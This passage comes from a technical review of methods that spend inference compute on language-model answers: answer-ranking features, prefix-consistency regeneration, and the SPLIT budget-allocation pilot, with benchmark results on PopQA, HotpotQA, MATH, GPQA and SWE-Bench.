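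- its distance in meaning from the average of all the answers, weighted by votes;
- how far the least typical step of a chain strays from the chain's overall topic, averaged over the chains that give this answer;
- how often chains with this answer pass through similar intermediate points at similar stages.

The last three measures use a text-embedding model with 22.7 million parameters to turn answers and steps into vectors. This model needs little compute compared with an 8B generator.

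In one example, the question is who wrote the novel *Intensity*. Stephen King received 47 votes and Dean Koontz, the correct answer, received 42. Stephen King is also slightly closer to the average answer, so neither vote count nor closeness to the average would select the correct answer by itself. The ranker has to learn which combinations of features go with correct answers.

Marina and colleagues tested the ranker on up to 99 chains from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used questions from HotpotQA, MATH-500 and PopQA, which often asks about obscure facts. The middle columns, calculated from the reported savings, show how many plain votes it took to match the ranker.

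| Task | Plain votes to match 5 ranked chains | Plain votes to match 15 ranked chains | Relative gain with 99 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 13 | 50 | 6.8% |
| HotpotQA | 8 | 42 | 8.0% |
| MATH-500 | 8 | 21 | 3.6% |

The gains in the last column are relative and correspond to roughly two or three percentage points. Part of the gain on the first two tasks may come from the scoring method, which counts any answer containing the reference answer as correct. This favours longer answers, and the ranker has access to answer length.

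The ranker needs training questions from the task it will be used on. A version trained on MATH averaged 59.8% on MATH-500, while versions trained on PopQA and HotpotQA averaged 52.4% and 49.9%. Transfer between the two factual tasks was much better, losing less than two points in either direction.

### Regenerating the end of a chain

*Prefix consistency* needs neither a verifier nor labelled training data. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) keep the first 75% of each chain, have the generator write the rest again, and check whether the answer stays the same. This requires generating about 1.25 chains instead of one. In the version with the strongest weighting, an answer gets a weight of 1 if both endings reach it, and if the endings disagree, each of their answers gets 1/8.

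The method works because correct answers come back more often than wrong ones. With GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of hard science problems, the generator repeated correct answers 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3% of the time. Let $r_C$ and $r_W$ be these two rates, and let $\pi$ be the share of first attempts that are correct. If there is only one wrong answer, disagreeing pairs add equal weight to both sides and cancel out. With many chains, the correct answer then wins if

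$$\pi\,r_C > (1-\pi)\,r_W$$

This is the same condition as for a filtered vote, except that the repetition rate replaces the verifier's acceptance rate. At the rates above, the correct answer could win with just over 25% of the chains, compared with 50% in a plain vote. The 25% figure is probably optimistic for the hardest problems, where the generator repeated correct answers less often.

Iwase and colleagues tested five open reasoning models on four benchmarks. They measured how many tokens each method needed to gain 99% of the accuracy that plain voting adds to a single chain before it levels off. Prefix consistency needed 4.6 times fewer tokens than plain voting at the median, and up to 21 times fewer.

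Setting the target at 99% of the distance makes these savings look larger than they would be for most uses. With GPT-OSS-120B on the science problems, plain voting covered 90% of the distance with 107,000 tokens per problem but needed 2.5 million to cover 99%. Those extra tokens raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 49.8%. Prefix consistency needed about a twentieth as many tokens as plain voting to cover 99% of the distance, but about two thirds as many to cover 75%.

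Prefix consistency can also raise the final accuracy. For Ministral-3-14B on AIME 2025, plain voting levelled off at 57.6%, while prefix consistency reached 61.6%. But for Nemotron-3-30B on the same benchmark, where single chains were right 90% of the time, prefix consistency needed more tokens than plain voting. A rule that stops sampling once one answer has a safe lead needed only about a fifth of plain voting's tokens there.

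Iwase and colleagues found that signals taken from the original chain, such as the generator's confidence, often barely separated right from wrong answers on hard problems, which agrees with Althoubi's results. Regenerating the ending may do better because it collects new evidence, but it requires a system that lets the program resume a partly written chain.

### Choosing the split from a labelled pilot

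The best use of a budget depends on the generator, the verifier and the task, so a developer can run a small pilot first. Iyengar described a method for this, SPLIT, in October 2026. The developer collects typically 8 to 64 attempts at each of a set of questions with known answers, and records which attempts are correct and which the verifier accepts. SPLIT estimates how the rates of correctness and acceptance vary between questions and puts them into the success formula for accepted chains. It then predicts the result of every combination of generators, attempts and checks that fits the budget, and picks the best.

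Iyengar fitted the method on half of the questions in each dataset and tested it on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each way of choosing lost compared with the best choice in hindsight. The MATH column covers choosing which generators to use and how often, with a simulated verifier. The other two columns cover choosing how many times language models should judge each answer.

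| Way of choosing | MATH | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Rule adapted from Singhi and colleagues | 11.95 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always the strongest generator | 12.35 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Always one judgment per answer | Not tested | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine judgments per answer | Not tested | 1.69 | 3.84 |

The losses of about 12 points on MATH are less serious than they look, because they come from budgets too small for even one chain from the 70B generator. These two rules therefore returned nothing, which a developer would notice at once. The results for the judges are more informative. Nine judgments per answer raised success on GPQA when the number of answers was fixed. In this comparison, each judgment used as much of the budget as a new answer, and always using nine lost more than always using one.

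On the software issues in SWE-Bench Verified, SPLIT varied the strictness of the verifier's threshold with the number of attempts. It used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. It lost 0.33 points, while a fixed threshold of 0.5 lost 2.62. A version of SPLIT that assumed the same verifier accuracy on every issue lost 2.36, only slightly less than the fixed threshold. An automatic choice between the two versions lost 0.56.

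SPLIT can choose well even when its predictions are far from accurate, because it only has to rank the options correctly. In the MATH test, its largest prediction error averaged 11.1 points, but most of the error affected all the options alike. The ranking also depends on what the developer pays for. When Iyengar set prices so that larger models cost no more per token than smaller ones, always using the strongest generator beat SPLIT by about half a point on programming problems.

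Iyengar also simulated programs that stop working on a problem at the first accepted answer. On programming problems, stopping early used 5% to 25% less of the budget with the same success rate. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems raised the success rate by 0.56 points on average.

A pilot with 32 chains for each of 64 MATH problems takes 2,048 chains per generator, and the developer must repeat it when the generator changes. This makes sense for a system that will answer many thousands of questions, but not for one that will answer a few hundred.

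SPLIT covers systems that return one accepted or top-scored answer, but not weighted votes. To evaluate voting, a developer can draw random subsets of the pilot's chains and count the votes with and without the scores, choosing subset sizes that use the same compute. With a 1.5B generator and a 7B verifier, 5 scored chains use about as much compute as 28 unscored ones, so the pilot needs well over 28 chains per question.
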